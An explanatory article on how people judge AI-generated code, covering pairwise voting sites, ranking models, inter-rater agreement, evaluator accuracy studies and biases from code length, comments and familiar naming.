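# Bias and logical contradiction in human judgements of AI-generated code

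## How people judge AI-written code, and how a judgement can fail

Human evaluation of AI-generated code means asking people whether a language model's program is correct, how good it is, or which of two programs is better. These evaluators are paid annotators, volunteers, or developers in the middle of their own work. Automatic tests can check some of the same qualities, but a test suite checks only what its writer included, and no test measures whether a colleague will find the code easy to change.

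Evaluators' answers can be biased or incoherent, and the two failures are easy to confuse. Answers are biased when a feature unrelated to quality, such as a program's position on the screen, pushes them in one direction. An evaluator's answers are incoherent when they contradict one another, but even badly biased answers can be perfectly consistent.

### How evaluators give their answers

The simplest question to ask evaluators is whether a program is correct. Anyone who knows the true answers can then calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect programs that evaluators accept.

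Rating several aspects of a program shows where it is weak, which a single vote cannot do. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had developers review three programs that build an evolutionary tree from raw DNA sequences, one each from GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. The developers rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with 14 statements about each program's structure, comments and ease of use.

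In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two programs for the same task and picks the better one. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website for such votes. A visitor types a request, receives programs from two unnamed models, runs both, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both bad". The visitor can also vote on criteria such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability. The site shows nothing until both programs have finished running, so that a fast model cannot collect votes for its speed. Without the option of a tie, an evaluator comparing two equally good programs can only guess, and the guess later looks like inconsistency. Some datasets still drop ties. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, presents 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites with every tie removed, and keeps only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes using the sites.

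Developers also judge code without intending to. Copilot Arena, which Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built as an extension to a popular code editor, shows two suggested completions. Tab inserts the upper one, Shift and Tab together insert the lower one, and a developer who wants neither keeps typing. Each insertion counts as a vote. Developers vote while doing real tasks and have to live with their choices. But the median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, and more than 4.5 million suggestions produced only 11,604 votes, so the data cover only the rare cases in which a developer accepted a suggestion. Developers voted even less often when the suggestions were slow to appear.

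Code review has the most direct consequence. A developer reads a proposed change, comments on it, and either approves it for merging into the shared code or sends it back. Reviewers normally write free text, which is hard to compare across people, so Szych and Schwerk wrote their 14 statements to avoid this problem.

A review decides whether one change is accepted, while votes have wider effects. Researchers pool votes to rank models, and developers use them to train reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model's score then serves as the training signal for another model, which can learn to produce answers that suit any habit the evaluators share.

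### Two things an evaluator may be judging

Some questions about a program have an answer that does not depend on the evaluator. An oracle is an independent check that supplies this answer, such as a thorough test suite for correctness or a measured running time for speed. Where an oracle exists, bias is a consistent error in one direction, and its size can be measured. Suppose evaluators accept 20% of wrong programs that have few comments and 35% of equally wrong programs that have many. The extra comments would have raised the rate of mistaken acceptance by 15 percentage points.

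Other questions about code have no right answer apart from the developer's preference. For example, a Python programmer can go through a list with an ordinary loop or a compact one-line construction. Both work, so a developer who finds one-liners hard to read isn't wrong to choose the loop. In *CodeAlignBench*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) separated preference from correctness by giving 30 developers pairs of programs that had both passed every test and asking which they preferred, by any criteria.

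Calling a preference biased requires first saying which features should not influence it. Screen position clearly should not, because it is not a property of the program. Whether length should depends on what is being judged. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) replaces human votes with measurements, and for one of its goals, conciseness, it pairs the longest and shortest solutions to each problem. Length is the quality being judged in that comparison, but it should not influence a vote on correctness.

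The criteria for judging code can also change with the setting. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' choices with those of automated judges, which are language models used in place of human evaluators, on editor completions, requested edits and chat answers. The criteria on which developers and automated judges differed varied by setting. In completions, for example, the automated judges gave too much weight to whether the code functioned and too little to its clarity. Mittal and colleagues conclude that there are several notions of good code. A disagreement between a developer and an automated judge does not prove that the developer is biased.

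The DNA project shows that whether a judgement is wrong can depend on the question it answers. After the ten developers had reviewed the programs, Szych and Schwerk asked which one they would choose if they had to work on one of them. Six picked Claude's and four picked DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek program had passed five of seven correctness tests, no Claude attempt had passed more than three, and the GPT-4.1 program, which had passed four, got no votes. The six were wrong if they believed that Claude's program was the most correct, but the tests do not contradict them if they meant that they would rather repair well-organised code than extend disorganised code. The wording of the question favours the second reading, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The tests are also open to question, because every program failed two of them, and Szych and Schwerk suspect that vague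 wording in the prompts was partly to blame.

Larger samples leave the same ambiguity. Chi and colleagues compared the ranking of ten models in Copilot Arena with their rankings on standard test-based benchmarks, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.1 or lower for most of the benchmarks, but 0.62 for votes on coding questions at Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. They attribute the gap to their users' more realistic tasks. People may also be rewarding real qualities that tests miss, or voters on both sites may share a bias, and a correlation cannot distinguish these explanations.

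### Three programs and four evaluators

A small invented example separates the kinds of failure. The task is to return the median of a list of numbers.

- Program A has 10 lines and is always right.
- Program B has 25 lines and crashes on an empty list.
- Program C has 60 lines, many of them comments, and gives a wrong answer for every list of even length.

A is more correct than B, and B is more correct than C. Each evaluator sees all three pairs twice, with the order on screen reversed the second time, and gives six answers.

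The careful evaluator reads and runs the code, picks the better program nine times in ten, and makes independent errors. The careless one flips a coin. The third always picks the longest program, and the fourth always picks the one that appears first.

| Evaluator | Right answers out of six | Pairs (of three) that get two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5.4 on average | 0.54 on average |
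| Careless | 3 on average | 1.5 on average |
| Always the longest | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first on screen | 3 | 3 |

Careful and careless evaluators both make random errors, which are mistakes without a pattern. Pooling answers reduces random error. When five careful evaluators vote independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. Evaluators who guess at random add no information, but the votes of a large group of them split about evenly instead of favoring one answer.

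The other two evaluators are biased, because something irrelevant to correctness determines their answers. Pooling does not help, since a thousand evaluators who always pick the longest program give the same six wrong answers as one. A biased evaluator can still be right. If A had been the longest program and C the shortest, with B in between, the evaluator who always picks the longest would have given six correct answers, even though length is irrelevant to correctness.

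An evaluator's answers are incoherent when, taken together, they break a stated rule. One such rule is that the choice within a pair must not change when the order on screen changes. Another is transitivity, which requires an evaluator who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Three choices that break transitivity form a loop, called a circular triad.

The evaluator who always picks the longest program breaks neither rule. A program's length is the same wherever it appears, so this evaluator ranks C over B over A every time. The careful evaluator is the best of the four, but gives at least one pair two different answers in about 45% of such sessions. The fourth evaluator chooses by position, the only feature that changes when a pair is reversed, so reversing the order reveals the inconsistency. Without the reversal, detecting it depends on which program happens to come first in each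 pair. If the first programs in the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C are A, B and A, this evaluator's answers are consistent. If C comes first in the last pair instead, they form a loop.

To screen evaluators, Mehralian and colleagues repeated five tasks and disqualified developers whose preferences were inconsistent between the two showings. This check detects evaluators who choose at random, but not those who consistently prefer long programs. It detects a preference for the first position only if the order of the programs changes between showings. If the rule tolerated no mismatches, it would also disqualify the careful evaluator in the example about 63% of the time.

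### From votes to a ranking

Most rankings of models from pairwise votes, including those of Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena, rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a single number, its strength b, and derives from the difference in strengths the chance that one option beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b_B − b_A))

With b_A = 1.5 and b_B = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and A wins about 73% of votes. If the strengths are equal, A wins 50%. In practice, the strengths are unknown, and a computer searches for the values that make the observed votes most probable.

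Because each option has a single strength, the differences between strengths add up. If a third option has strength −0.5, B beats it 73% of the time and A must beat it 88%. If voters instead prefer the third option to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices.

The model does not account for why an evaluator chose one program over another. Votes from evaluators who always pick the longest program fit it perfectly, and the estimated strengths then rank the programs by length. If evaluators always pick the first program on screen and the site randomises the order, as Chi and colleagues did, their votes favour neither program and pull every win rate towards 50%. If such evaluators cast half the votes in the 73% example, A's share drops to about 62%, and the estimated gap in strength falls from 1 to 0.47.

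Both projects give each model's estimated strength a margin of error by redrawing the votes at random many times and recalculating. The margin reflects only random error, so more votes narrow it just as much when a shared bias has inflated the estimate.

### What agreement between evaluators means

Where no oracle exists, researchers often report agreement, meaning how often different evaluators give the same answer. Raw agreement can make evaluators look more consistent than they are, since two people who guess will match some of the time. Chance-corrected statistics subtract a baseline to account for this. The most common one for two evaluators is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each evaluator kept the same proportion of yes and no answers but assigned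 them independently. A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more than the baseline, and by a common convention values above 0.6 are acceptable. For example, if two evaluators agree on 84 of 100 programs and each accepts 50, the baseline is 50% and kappa is 0.68. If they still agree on 84 but each accepts 90, the baseline rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.11. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns about this effect of lopsided answers, and adds that the baseline depends on assumptions about how people would answer, so calling it "chance" is imprecise.

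Mittal and colleagues checked how often a majority of annotators chose the same program as the developer who had cast the original vote. They matched on 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits. If chance agreement is 50%, which assumes both options were chosen equally often, agreement corrected for chance is 0.67, 0.40 and 0.33. Each figure is based on 30 examples, so one changed answer moves the raw percentage by more than three points. A mismatch may be a mistake by the developer or the annotators, or a real difference in taste between the person who needed the code and people who did not. High agreement can also reflect a shared bias, since two evaluators who always pick the longest program agree on every pair and have a kappa of 1.

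## How accurate and how consistent evaluators are on code

The best baseline for evaluators' accuracy comes from tasks where an oracle supplies the right answer.

### Choosing the better of two programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built a set of such tasks called CodePrefBench. It contains 1,364 pairs of programs, and for 1,219 of them an oracle determines which program is better:

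- In 660 correctness pairs, one program is right and the other failed a thorough test suite.
- In 352 efficiency pairs, both programs work, but one needs fewer processor instructions.
- In 207 security pairs, one program has a known weakness and the other is a repaired version. A static analyser, which scans code for weaknesses without running it, checked the repair.

Eighteen software developers judged the pairs. Three judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. A judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, with 6.8 for correctness and about 9 for efficiency or security. Even at California's minimum wage, the three judgements cost about $6.10 per pair.

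The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. A tie counts as half a right answer, so developers who called every pair a tie would score 50%, the same as developers who flipped coins. On security, the developers marked 73.9% of pairs as equally secure, and those ties alone contribute about 37 of the 59.7 points. Working back from the published percentages gives the approximate number of pairs with each outcome:

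| Objective | Better program chosen | Tie | Worse program chosen | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 498 | 124 | 38 | 93% |
| Efficiency | 245 | 37 | 70 | 78% |
| Security | 47 | 153 | 7 | 87% |

Developers had their lowest published scores on security mostly because they saw no difference between the two programs; they rarely picked the vulnerable one. On efficiency they seldom called a tie, and they picked the slower program in one pair out of five. Wrong choices do more harm than ties when the answers train a reward model, because they train it to score the worse program higher, whereas a tie adds no information.

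The developers' confidence ratings did little to identify these errors. They never reported low confidence in an annotation, and reported very high confidence in 31.8% of correctness judgements, 19.2% of security judgements and 11.3% of efficiency judgements. Liu and colleagues suggest that generalist programmers lack the expertise to judge security. Some of the ties may also be defensible. For example, a static analyser might flag an outdated hashing function wherever it appears, but a developer could reasonably consider it harmless in a program that has nothing to protect.

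A single developer may be less accurate than these majorities. If the three developers never called a tie and made independent errors, each would need to be right about 75% of the time for the majority to reach 84.9%. If they tended to miss the same subtle bugs, a single developer's accuracy would be closer to the majority's.

The correctness score may also overstate how well the developers judge correctness. In every correctness pair, a person wrote the right program and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a developer who simply preferred code that looked human-written would have scored well. Liu and colleagues also left out pairs in which neither program was better, so the remaining pairs were clear-cut.

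Liu and colleagues gave the same pairs to automated judges. The best scored 68.9% on correctness, well below the developers, but 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security. The judges were models from 2024, so the comparison is now only of historical interest.

### Reading code and running it

An evaluator who only reads a program has to work out in their head what it will do. In the invented median task, a reader who traces Program C with the list 3, 1, 2 gets the right answer and may stop there. Running it on a list of four numbers exposes its error immediately, regardless of its comments. But running a program only shows how it behaves on the inputs the evaluator tries, so an evaluator who never enters an empty list will miss the crash in Program B.

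Evaluators learn even less from reading code when the result is something to look at or use. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of two models that each wrote a photo gallery website. Both versions look reasonable, and it is hard to tell from the code which is better. When the pages run, one shows a working high-resolution grid and the other falls short.

For this reason, Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena to run the code. Voters can use the resulting web page, game or diagram, then edit the code and run it again. In five months from February 2025, users at more than 500 internet addresses had 14,123 conversations with ten models on the site. Fifteen volunteer experts, working under written guidelines, contributed alongside the public. The researchers kept only conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had run, leaving 4,731 votes.

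The separate votes on criteria, which also cover explainability and interface design, come only from people who chose to give them. Zhuo and colleagues concede that some criteria, such as efficiency, are hard to quantify, and they encouraged annotators to explain their reasons.

BigCodeArena measured how much execution improves judgements for automated judges, but not for people. Code ran in every conversation behind its 4,731 human votes, so there is no comparison group of voters who only read the code. For the automated judges, Zhuo and colleagues had 15 models predict the human votes twice, first from the code alone and then with logs or screenshots from running it. Thirteen improved. The most accurate, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. Guessing evenly among A, B and a tie would give about 33%. The other two models got worse, and one of them fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

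Even the improvement may not be a gain in accuracy. The voters had seen the programs run, so an automated judge given the same output is more likely to agree with them, whether or not they are right. To measure whether running programs makes people more accurate, an experiment would need to randomly assign evaluators to read or run the same programs and check both groups' judgements against an oracle.

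In their notes, the developers who judged CodePrefBench's code pairs said they were more confident about correctness partly because they could test it by hand, while efficiency and security were harder to check. They were also most accurate on correctness, which hints that testing helped, but the three sets of pairs differ in too many other ways to attribute their accuracy to it.

### Near-ties between models

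Votes on BigCodeArena often split almost evenly between two models, even though the voters had seen the programs run. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, grouped the votes by pairs of models and dropped the ties. Lee called a pair a near-tie if neither model won more than 60% of the remaining votes (a preference margin δ, or distance from 50%, of at most 0.10). On BigCodeArena, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were near-ties, compared with 6 of 34 (17.6%) on Chatbot Arena.

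Small margins require many votes. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes needed is approximately

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A margin of 0.10 requires about 263 votes and a margin of 0.05 about 1,052, because halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula gives about 1,095 votes for 0.049, the median margin among BigCodeArena's near-ties, but Lee reports 1,364.

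Ten models form 45 pairs, so 4,731 votes come to about 105 per pair. This is enough to reliably detect a model that wins 66% of the votes against its rival, but far too few to determine which model is better in a typical near-tie. Ranking all ten models together distinguishes them somewhat better, because the Bradley–Terry model also uses each model's results against the other eight. But Lee's figures are optimistic because they leave out ties, which are most common between closely matched models. In Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among near-tied pairs.

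Lee takes the higher share of near-ties in BigCodeArena as a sign that code is intrinsically difficult to evaluate, even with execution. The comparison is too loose to establish this:

- **Vote thresholds.** Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as ten votes, but required at least 200 in Chatbot Arena. In a sample of ten votes, a model that truly wins 70% of the time looks like a near-tie about a third of the time. Two equal models fail to look like one about as often.
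- **Number of pairs.** Ten models cannot form 66 different pairs. The analysis may have counted some pairs twice, once in each order, which would have divided their votes and added noise.
- **Choice of models.** BigCodeArena's ten models were all leading models of their time and may have been similar in quality. In that case, an even split is the right result and not a sign that evaluators struggled.

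Small biases can change a ranking when models are nearly tied. If a model deserves 55% of the votes, a bias that shifts 5% of all votes to its opponent produces an even split.

### Agreement on separate criteria

Evaluators might agree more when they judge one criterion at a time, but there is little evidence about this for code itself. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied both tasks but collected human ratings only for code summaries, which are short texts that describe what a function does. For code generation, they compared eight automated judges' verdicts on 2,686 functions with test results, and no person rated the functions.

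Crupi and colleagues had nine people with master's degrees in computing rate 1,163 code summaries, some written by developers and some by language models. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works with more than two raters.

| Criterion for the summary | Java | Python |
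|---|---|---|
| Covers what the code does | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Contains nothing unnecessary | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Is fluent and easy to understand | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Agreement was highest on the criterion that raters can check against the code, and lower on the two that depend more on taste. Clear instructions may have helped. In an older set of ratings by 226 developers, Crupi and colleagues found an alpha of only about 0.2 for how well summaries covered the code. They credit their own higher figures to guidelines that defined each score. But they also had fewer raters and newer summaries, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference.

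These values do not apply to judgements of programs. A summary is short enough for evaluators to compare with its function line by line, but a program can fail on inputs that no evaluator thinks of.

The remaining part of CodePrefBench gives a rough idea of how often developers agree on which program they prefer. Liu and colleagues took 309 programming tasks, had one model write eight solutions to each, and kept the two whose text differed most. Three developers chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they found the two equal. Only 145 pairs (47%) entered the benchmark as free of conflicting preferences. The rest presumably include both disagreements and ties, in unknown proportions. Liu and colleagues note that two programs often have different strengths, so either choice can be reasonable.

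Agreement can also vary by criterion within a single review. The ten developers in Szych and Schwerk's DNA project disagreed sharply over whether DeepSeek's program was overengineered. They gave their most negative ratings to the comments in GPT-4.1's program. An automatic quality scanner had given both programs its top grade for maintainability, so it could not have settled the dispute or revealed the poor comments.

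### Maintainers and patches that pass the tests

Maintainers decide which changes enter a project's shared code, and they know that code far better than a hired evaluator does. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source projects. METR's main analysis covered only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

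METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones, and METR did not tell them that those patches had been merged.

They accepted only about 68% of the reference patches, and so rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had approved. With 47 patches, the underlying acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

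The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and they put about 85% of the reference patches at 80% or higher. At least half of the rejected reference patches must therefore have been nearly ready. METR concludes that personal judgement plays a role in the last stage of acceptance. Disagreement over finishing touches is a less convincing explanation for the other 15%, which the maintainers placed further from completion.

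The rejection rate does not measure how often maintainers contradict themselves, because someone else may have approved the original patch and the project's standards may have changed since. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. METR did not have two maintainers review the same patch, so the experiment gives no rate of agreement between them. It had only one maintainer each for Sphinx and pytest, so the results for those projects cannot separate the maintainer's strictness from the project's. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same problem repeatedly with patches from different models.

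Because maintainers also rejected some of the reference patches, a rejected AI patch is not necessarily a failure of the AI. METR therefore treats the reference patches' 68% acceptance rate as the highest a model could expect and divides each model's rate by it, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below their test pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

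Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the adjusted score is too high. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates for AI patches are already dated, but the rate for the reference patches does not depend on any model.

The tests are not perfectly accurate either. The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they judged that the patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects may also reject valid solutions, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. When METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem, though METR had not chosen these patches at random.

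Crupi and colleagues found two kinds of error in CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 programming problems. For 59 problems, the benchmark's reference solution failed the tests. For another 27, a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as zero, passed the tests. The researchers excluded all 86 problems before using the tests to judge answers.

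## Length, comments and familiar style

An evaluator can see a program's length, comments and layout at a glance, but needs minutes of reading or testing to find out whether the program works. These features can be good reasons to prefer one program to another because they affect how easily people can read and change the code, but they do not make it correct. Evaluators who cannot easily check correctness may judge it by these features instead.

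### Length and thoroughness

Checking for missing files and empty lists takes extra lines, so an evaluator who has seen many short programs crash may come to associate long code with care. But extra lines can also repeat work or guard against situations that never occur. In the invented median task, the 60-line Program C is the longest and the only one that fails on ordinary lists.

Length is a legitimate consideration in deciding which program to maintain. It usually counts against the longer program, because someone has to read and update every line. But when judging correctness, the evaluator should credit a check that works, whether it takes two lines or ten.

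Chat assistants surround code with prose, so an answer can look thorough even when the code is short. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied such answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The error rates they found are now only of historical interest, but they also recorded how people read the answers.

Kabir and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked each reply against the accepted human answer and other sources, such as official documentation. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies, and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. Of the wrong replies, 54% showed a misunderstanding of the question, while only 28% had errors in the code itself. ChatGPT's replies averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words)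 and the human answers 214, but the human answers varied far more in length, so ChatGPT's reply was not always longer.

Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's replies with the human answers. Eleven were students and one was a working engineer. The researchers drew eight questions at random, and ChatGPT had got five of them wrong. Each participant had 20 minutes to rate as many pairs of answers as they could and choose the answer they preferred in each pair. The order was random, and all answers had the same font and code format. Participants could search the web, except for Stack Overflow, and run the code. Together they rated 56 pairs.

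Participants preferred the human answer about 65% of the time and ChatGPT's about 35%. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. However, ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so if participants reached all the questions equally often and their preferences had nothing to do with correctness, about 63% of the preferred answers would still have been wrong. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times (the exact number is unclear, since the published 34.82% would be 19.5 of the 56 pairs), so the difference between 63% and 77% amounts to three answers. The result suggests that correctness had little to do with the cases in which participants chose ChatGPT, but it does not show that wrong answers attracted them.

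In interviews, seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions made them believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between missed errors and familiarity with the topic.

The ratings provide little evidence that participants simply liked longer answers. On a five-point scale, they rated ChatGPT's answers about as comprehensive as the human ones (3.98 against 3.89) but marked them down for conciseness (3.69 against 4.16). ChatGPT's answers were also more formal and more assertively worded, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of these differences. Participants could usually tell which answer came from ChatGPT, so their opinion of it may also have influenced their judgements.

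### Explanation in completions, edits and chat

A larger set of choices suggests that how much explanation people want depends on what they are doing. Mittal and colleagues used a method called TRACE to compare how people and 13 automated judges weigh the qualities of code. They analysed about 500 human choices each for completions, edits and chat answers.

GPT-4o proposed criteria after looking at 90 pairs sampled from each setting, and three engineers explained their own preferences on 30 pairs. A language model merged the results into ten criteria for each setting. GPT-5.1 then compared the two answers in every pair on each criterion and recorded which did better or whether they were equal. It scored each pair with the answers in both orders, and the researchers treated contradictory scores as a tie.

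Finally, the researchers fitted separate logistic regressions to the choices of the people and of each automated judge. A logistic regression estimates how much each criterion changes the odds that an answer wins. Apart from any constant term, it has the form

log(P(B wins) / P(A wins)) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

Here s₁ is 1 if B does better on the first criterion, −1 if A does better, and 0 if they are equal. The weight β₁ is the influence of that criterion. The gap between an automated judge and people is the judge's weight minus the people's weight.

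In chat, four automated judges gave detectably more weight than people to a criterion called "Code Explanation and Clarity", with gaps between 0.28 and 0.36. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as the judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones. The judges had been instructed not to let length influence their verdicts.

The numbers do not fully support that summary. The criterion rewards clear, detailed explanation, which is not the same as length. A gap also does not show whether people's own weight is positive or negative. GPT-5's gap of 0.355, for example, is compatible with either. Suppose two answers differ only on this criterion. If people's weight is −0.2, they prefer less explanation and choose the better-explained answer 45% of the time, while GPT-5 chooses it 54% of the time. If their weight is +0.2, they prefer more explanation, and the figures are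 55% and 64%.

Each setting also had a conciseness criterion, which is closer to length. None of the 13 automated judges differed detectably from people on conciseness in any setting.

The results better support the more modest claim that the setting affects how much people value explicitness and explanation compared with automated judges. In chat, people gave explanation less weight than several judges did. In completions, they gave more weight than the judges did to code with explicit logic. For example, one developer choosing between two versions of a function for analysing stock prices inserted the one that spelled out the starting value, while five of the eight automated judges with a consistent preference chose the more minimal one. In edits, people also gave more weight than most judges did to a clarity criterion that included detailed documentation, although one judge, Skywork Critic,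 valued it more than they did.

Several factors may explain the difference. The median chat answer was about 50 times as long as the median completion, so chat users already had plenty to read. Mittal and colleagues had also excluded chat requests that mainly asked for an explanation, which removed the people most likely to want one. Developers who accept a completion or an edit keep the code in their own files, where slightly more explicit code can save work later.

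If the direction of the length effect varies in this way, a correction estimated in one setting could make results worse in another. For example, an analyst who assumed that voters always reward long answers would penalise length even where voters already dislike it.

The evidence for these differences has several weaknesses:

- **The data are observational.** Nobody lengthened an explanation while keeping the code the same. If longer explanations tended to accompany worse code, people would appear to dislike explanation when they were really rejecting the code.
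- **A language model scored the criteria.** GPT-5.1 gave similar scores when it repeated the task, with a correlation of 0.91, but it may be consistently wrong about what a developer finds clear.
- **Some gaps are probably chance.** Thirteen judges, ten criteria and three settings make 390 comparisons, so about 20 would cross the 95% threshold even if no real differences existed. Mittal and colleagues found 35. Only six were in edits, where chance alone would produce six or seven.
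- **Every judge was compared with the same estimate for people.** If that estimate is off, several judges will show the same false gap. Pooling the judges, as Mittal and colleagues also did, does not remove this problem.
- **The completion sample is selective.** It contains only cases in which the developer chose the second suggestion. This excludes people who accepted the first without reading on, but the remaining choices may not be typical.

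The human choices may also partly reflect personal preferences, since other annotators did not always agree with the original users. A regression on these choices describes an average over people who may want different things.

### Comments as evidence

Comments describe code in ordinary language, so they are usually easier to read than the code itself, but they can be false. If a line in Program C has the comment "average the two middle values", a reader may assume without checking that the line does this. When a language model writes both the code and the comment, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

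Evaluators can reasonably prefer a program with good comments if other people will have to maintain it, and can reasonably use the comments to understand what the programmer intended. But comments are a source of bias when they change an evaluator's judgement of whether the code works, because deleting every comment from an ordinary program doesn't change what it does.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments affect how much AI-written code programmers use. They asked 173 people with JavaScript experience to solve a programming problem alone, then gave them a ChatGPT solution either with or without comments. Participants could then revise their work using all, some or none of that solution.

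Li and colleagues measured adoption by comparing each participant's final code with the AI's solution. They counted matching lines, ignoring comments and spacing, and also used a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs. This is better than asking participants what they would do, because it records their actual behaviour. The researchers expected comments to increase adoption, and found that comments had a significant effect regardless of the programmers' expertise.

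The experiment shows that comments matter to adoption, but it cannot show that they cause mistakes. Every solution participants received was correct, so using more of it was not an error. The researchers also generated the two versions of each solution with separate prompts, so the code itself may have differed in ways that made one version easier to adopt. A cleaner experiment would make the second version by deleting the comments from the first, and would include incorrect programs.

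Comments may also make code seem more readable regardless of their quality, according to an earlier experiment by Börstler and Paech that Li and colleagues describe. However, a reader who finds a program readable can still reject it as wrong.

One experiment tested the effect on correctness more directly, though with assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers read short functions and AI-written assertions about their results. They had to assume that each function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

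The researchers paired each of 26 functions with a correct and an incorrect assertion. They then varied the comment that explained the assertion. The comment could match the assertion exactly, require more, require less, require more in some ways and less in others, or be absent. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists have in common. The correct assertion requires that every returned element appears in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates. The comment that requires less doesn't mention duplicates.

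Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a false positive rate of 51%. For the function that finds common elements, only 10% spotted the incorrect assertion. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They took less time to accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds) than to reject it (123 seconds).

Comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, although participants spent about 20 seconds longer on them. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with comments that left something out than with exact ones. Such a drop would take an evaluator who was right 67% of the time down to about 54%. Participants were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment, rating their confidence at 4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5.

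The evidence for the drop in accuracy is limited. The p-value is 0.037, and Kaufman and Murali did not correct for multiple comparisons. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, but each condition had only about 140 judgements, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

If comments made people more willing to believe an assertion, accuracy should rise on correct assertions and fall on incorrect ones. The researchers found no such difference between the two. Incomplete comments may therefore confuse readers and make them overconfident without making them more inclined to accept what they read.

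Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the English description first, formed an expectation, and then checked the code against it. This habit explains how a misleading comment could direct attention away from an error, but the sessions did not test that because every comment was accurate.

Liu and colleagues warned that AI-written comments may let faulty code "sound right". By default, they removed comments from the code pairs that tested correctness, efficiency and security, because comments should not affect those verdicts. They also removed comments from some of the data used to train their own preference models. The developers in their study therefore probably judged correctness on code without comments. Evaluators may be less accurate when a wrong program still has its persuasive comments.

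### Familiar names and layout

People follow code more easily when its names and layout are familiar, and they can take that ease as a sign that the code is correct. Suppose a program that computes a median stores its numbers in a variable called "sorted_values" but never sorts them. A reader who trusts the name has no reason to check that the numbers were sorted.

Programmers use recognisable features of this kind, known as beacons, to guess what code does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), whose own experiments concern language models, summarises earlier research on people, which suggests that descriptive names and beacons can help programmers but that misleading beacons can give them a false first interpretation. An evaluator can correct that interpretation before reaching a verdict by reading on or running the code.

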